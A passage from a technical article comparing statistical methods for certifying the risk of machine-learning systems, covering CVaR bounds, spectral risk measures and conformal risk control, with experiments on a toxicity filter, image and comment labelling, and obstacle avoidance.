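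A large part of the excess comes from photographs that may be worse than any in the calibration sample. Because the guarantee has to cover 500 cut-offs, each bound must hold with 99.99% confidence. At that confidence, as many as 1.8% of future photographs could have higher losses than any of the 500 in the sample, and the method assigns them the maximum loss of 1. They would make up 18% of the worst tenth, which adds at least 0.18 to the CVaR bound. But a loss of 1 seems very unlikely for any photograph, because the classifier would have to list every object that is absent and none that is present.

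Bounding the rate of severe losses directly can give a tighter bound than deriving it from CVaR. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the 500 calibration photographs had a loss of 0.5 or more. With the same correction for 500 cut-offs, the exact binomial bound on the rate of such losses would be about 3.9%, compared with 8.4% from the CVaR bound.

Loose bounds can also lead to a bad choice of cut-off. The crudest method in the comparison gave a CVaR bound of 1.0, and the cut-off it selected had a measured CVaR of 0.500, the same as listing everything or nothing. Presumably every cut-off had the same useless bound, so the method had no basis for choosing between them.

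None of the CVaR bounds failed in the 1,000 trials, although δ = 0.05 allowed about 50 failures. One reason is that the correction for 500 cut-offs ignores how similar the losses are at neighbouring cut-offs. But the method's bounds hold for all the summaries at once, so if an auditor later asks for a different summary, the engineer can supply it without collecting new data.

### A tighter bound for a toxicity filter

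In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave up this flexibility to get a tighter bound on a single chosen summary. They calculate the summary from the calibration losses and add a margin from the normal distribution:

upper bound = R̂ + z·σ̂/√n

For CVaR, R̂ is the CVaR of the n calibration losses, and z is 1.645 at 95% confidence. To get σ̂, the engineer replaces every loss below the sample quantile with that quantile, takes the standard deviation of the resulting losses, and divides it by 1−β.

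Chen and colleagues tested the bound on the toxicity filter from the section on quantiles, where a published classifier stands in for human raters. A version of that classifier retrained on skewed data supplied the automatic score for the cut-off. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts, measured the results on the rest, and used the same targets as before for CVaR at β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

The CVaR was still about 0.58 after removing the most toxic 5% of responses, about 0.36 after removing 10%, and about 0.14 after removing 20%. On the held-out prompts, the new bound and two older ones that cover the whole loss distribution all kept CVaR within the target. The new bound came closest to the target, and its advantage grew with β.

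Chen and colleagues measure the loss of usefulness by how many responses the model has to generate to get one that passes the filter. The average is two if half of the responses to a prompt pass, and twenty if one in twenty passes. A tighter bound allows a less strict cut-off, so the model needs fewer attempts. The number of attempts also fell as the automatic score agreed better with the simulated ratings, over rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.78. Improving the score can therefore make the chatbot more useful without weakening the certificate.

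The paper's theorem is asymptotic, although its guarantees are described as finite-sample in the introduction. Under the theorem, the confidence reaches the stated level in the limit, as the calibration set grows, provided that the losses vary continuously. Rare severe failures violate that assumption. With pattern D and 1,000 calibration scans, 37% of samples contain no complete miss. Every loss in such a sample is zero, so R̂, σ̂ and the upper bound on CVaR are all zero. The true CVaR is 0.02, so a bound that should hold 95% of the time is too low more than a third of the time. From the same sample, the conformal method in *Conformal Risk Training* would not certify a bound below about 0.02.

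### A comparison with 200 calibration cases

Shi and colleagues wanted a bound that is tight and valid for small samples. Suppose we have two new cases and two calibration losses, 0.1 and 0.3, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into three intervals. The new cases can fall into these intervals in six ways, counting only how many land in each, and all six are equally likely whatever the loss distribution.

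The method rounds each new loss up to the top of its interval. The larger of the two rounded losses is then 0.1 in one of the six outcomes, 0.3 in two and 1 in three. At β = 0.5, the CVaR of two cases is the larger loss, so the engineer can say with 50% confidence that the CVaR will be at most 0.3. With hundreds of cases there are too many outcomes to list, so the method samples them at random.

The certificate therefore concerns the CVaR of the next batch of cases, although Shi and colleagues also give a version for an unlimited number of cases. The batch size matters most in their version without δ, which limits the batch's CVaR on average. For a batch of one, the CVaR is that case's loss, so the guarantee limits only the mean loss.

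The experiments ran 1,000 trials, each with 200 calibration cases and a batch of 500 test cases. The loss was the share of true pixels or labels that the model missed. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.4 at β = 0.8, with 90% confidence. In the table, coverage is the share of trials in which the batch met the target, and the gap is the average distance between the batch's CVaR and 0.4.

| Task | Snell and colleagues: coverage, gap | Chen and colleagues: coverage | Shi and colleagues: coverage, gap |
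|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps | 100%, 0.324 | 84.4% | 93.5%, 0.120 |
| Listing objects in photographs | 100%, 0.325 | 84.1% | 95.9%, 0.082 |
| Labelling emotions in comments | 100%, 0.336 | 84.4% | 92.5%, 0.139 |

With the method of Snell and colleagues, a user who would have accepted a CVaR of 0.4 on the photographs got about 0.075, but the lists were longer. The classifier listed an average of 6.8 objects per photograph, compared with 3.3 under the new method, and 11.1 emotions per comment, compared with 5.4. Shi and colleagues report a 79% reduction in the gap, but that figure is for the average of the quantiles from 85% to 95%, which ignores the worst 5% of cases. For CVaR, the reductions were between 59% and 75%.

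Chen and colleagues' method fell short of the required 90% on all three tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because their bound is meant for the CVaR over all future cases, while the test used the CVaR of 500 cases, which also varies by chance. By a rough normal calculation, a bound that held for the true CVaR exactly 90% of the time would pass this test only about 86% of the time. Most of the shortfall may therefore come from testing on a sample of 500 cases, and the remaining two points from the small calibration set.

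None of these results concerns rare failures. A 0.4 limit at β = 0.8 allows complete misses in up to 8% of cases, and 200 cases are too few to certify a rate of 0.05%, even with better methods.

### Giving more weight to the far tail

CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight, which is why it can't tell D from A. Spectral risk measures are a wider family, in which the weight ψ(p) never falls as p rises, so a worse case never counts for less than a milder one. The mean and CVaR belong to this family. The quantile doesn't, because it gives all its weight to one point and none to anything worse. Another member is the Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing:

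ψ(p) = exp(γΦ⁻¹(p) − γ²/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, and a larger γ means more aversion to risk. With γ = 1.5, the weight is about 0.3 for the median case, 3.8 at p = 0.95, 10.6 at p = 0.99 and 33 at p = 0.999. The 95% CVaR uses a weight of 20 throughout its tail, so within that tail the Wang measure gives more weight only to the worst 0.3% of all cases. The Wang measure is 0.02 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.056 for D, so D ranks behind A. A complete failure that occurs once in a million uses scores only about 0.0006.

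In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) adapt conformal risk control to such measures and obtain a marginal guarantee. They weight each calibration loss by its position in the loss distribution, which they estimate from separate data, and assign the next case the largest weight and the maximum loss. For measures whose weight grows without limit, like Wang's, they cap the weight and lower the target to compensate.

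In their simulations, a vehicle had to steer around obstacles with a radius of 2 metres, using deliberately biased position estimates. The method added a safety buffer of 2.25 metres under the 90% CVaR and 2.36 metres under the Wang measure with γ = 1.5, so the Wang measure's extra weight on the far tail widened the buffer by 11 centimetres. In 1,000 runs with a moving obstacle, the vehicle avoided it every time under the CVaR version. A planner that also used CVaR but did not correct the biased predictions succeeded in 67.5% of runs. Since both planners used CVaR, this is evidence for calibrating against real errors, not for choosing one risk measure over another.

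Eom and Ersal's derivation assumes a continuous loss, and the method can give badly wrong results when most losses are exactly zero. In pattern B, 98% of scans have a loss of 0, so a loss of 0 is at position 0.98. Because this is above β = 0.95, the method would count every scan as part of the tail and weight them equally. It would report roughly the ordinary mean of 0.02 instead of the true CVaR of 0.4, and B would pass a limit of 0.05.

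The bounds of Snell and colleagues apply to spectral measures without this assumption, but they become looser as a measure puts more weight on the far tail, because they then depend more on cases that nobody has observed. The 1.8% of photographs that their sample couldn't rule out add at least 0.18 to the 90% CVaR bound, and would add about 0.28 under the Wang measure with γ = 1.5.

### Matching the guarantee to the harm

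A certified mean suits harm that is frequent and moderate, such as unhelpful answers from a support chatbot, where ten small harms are about as bad as one ten times as large. It has the tightest bounds and usually allows the least cautious setting. To check that the mean is a suitable choice, the engineer can calculate what share of the total calibration loss comes from the worst 1% of cases. That share is 1% in pattern A, 10% in C, 50% in B and 100% in D. If a few cases account for most of the total, the mean is largely an indirect measure of a rare failure, and she should certify the rate of that failure as well.

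If the people responsible can define the event they fear, such as instructions for making a weapon, they should certify its rate with an indicator loss. This requires a large calibration set, and often a system so cautious that it also refuses harmless requests. The certificate doesn't limit harm below the threshold, which is why Pattern C passes it, so it is useful to limit the mean loss as well. A good test of the definition is to move the threshold slightly and recount the failures. If the count changes a lot, many cases lie close to the threshold, and the certified rate depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice. An incident that everyone considers severe but the definition leaves out is clearer proof that the choice was wrong.

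For some harms, no single line separates severe from mild. Bad medical advice can do anything from wasting a patient's afternoon to killing her. CVaR fits this case if the loss scale reflects those degrees of harm, and a limit on the rate of the very worst outcome covers the failures that CVaR averages with milder ones. A limit like the one in the test certificate requires at least several hundred calibration cases, and the bound may be far above the true value.

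Two checks on the calibration losses can reveal a poor CVaR certificate. If most of the worst 5% of cases have no loss, as in D, the tail is too wide for the failure being studied, and the engineer should raise β or certify the failure's rate directly. If the bound is far above the CVaR of the calibration cases, most of the bound is due to the small sample, and more data would help more than a stricter setting. If the mix of inputs keeps changing and the operator learns each loss quickly, the online method Chen and colleagues published in 2026 is an alternative to a fixed certificate.

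CVaR is also the natural choice when a system might serve some group of users badly and nobody can say in advance which one. The engineer sets 1−β to the share of the smallest group she wants to protect. This can make the system more cautious than it needs to be, because CVaR also counts failures that strike at random. If repeated runs on the same inputs show that different inputs fail each time, a limit on the average loss for each input would allow a less cautious system. If later complaints come from a group whose share is smaller than 1−β, she set β too low. Once she can name the groups that matter, certifying each one separately is more direct, but every group then needs its own calibration set.

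A quantile guarantee with a small α addresses none of these concerns. It suits a promise about ordinary cases and needs the least data of the three, but it is the wrong choice for deciding which of two systems is safer.

When a system has many components, it is best to assemble it and certify the loss of the whole system, using whichever summary fits the harm. If that isn't possible, the buyer should ask suppliers for limits on failure rates, means or CVaRs, which she can add up. To limit the overall severe-failure rate to 0.05% with ten suppliers, each has to certify 0.005%, which takes at least 19,999 failure-free calibration cases per component. Even a small joint trial can then show whether adding up the limits was justified. If the whole system fails on inputs that every component handled correctly by its own measure, the harm comes from how the components interact, and separate certificates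 can't limit it.
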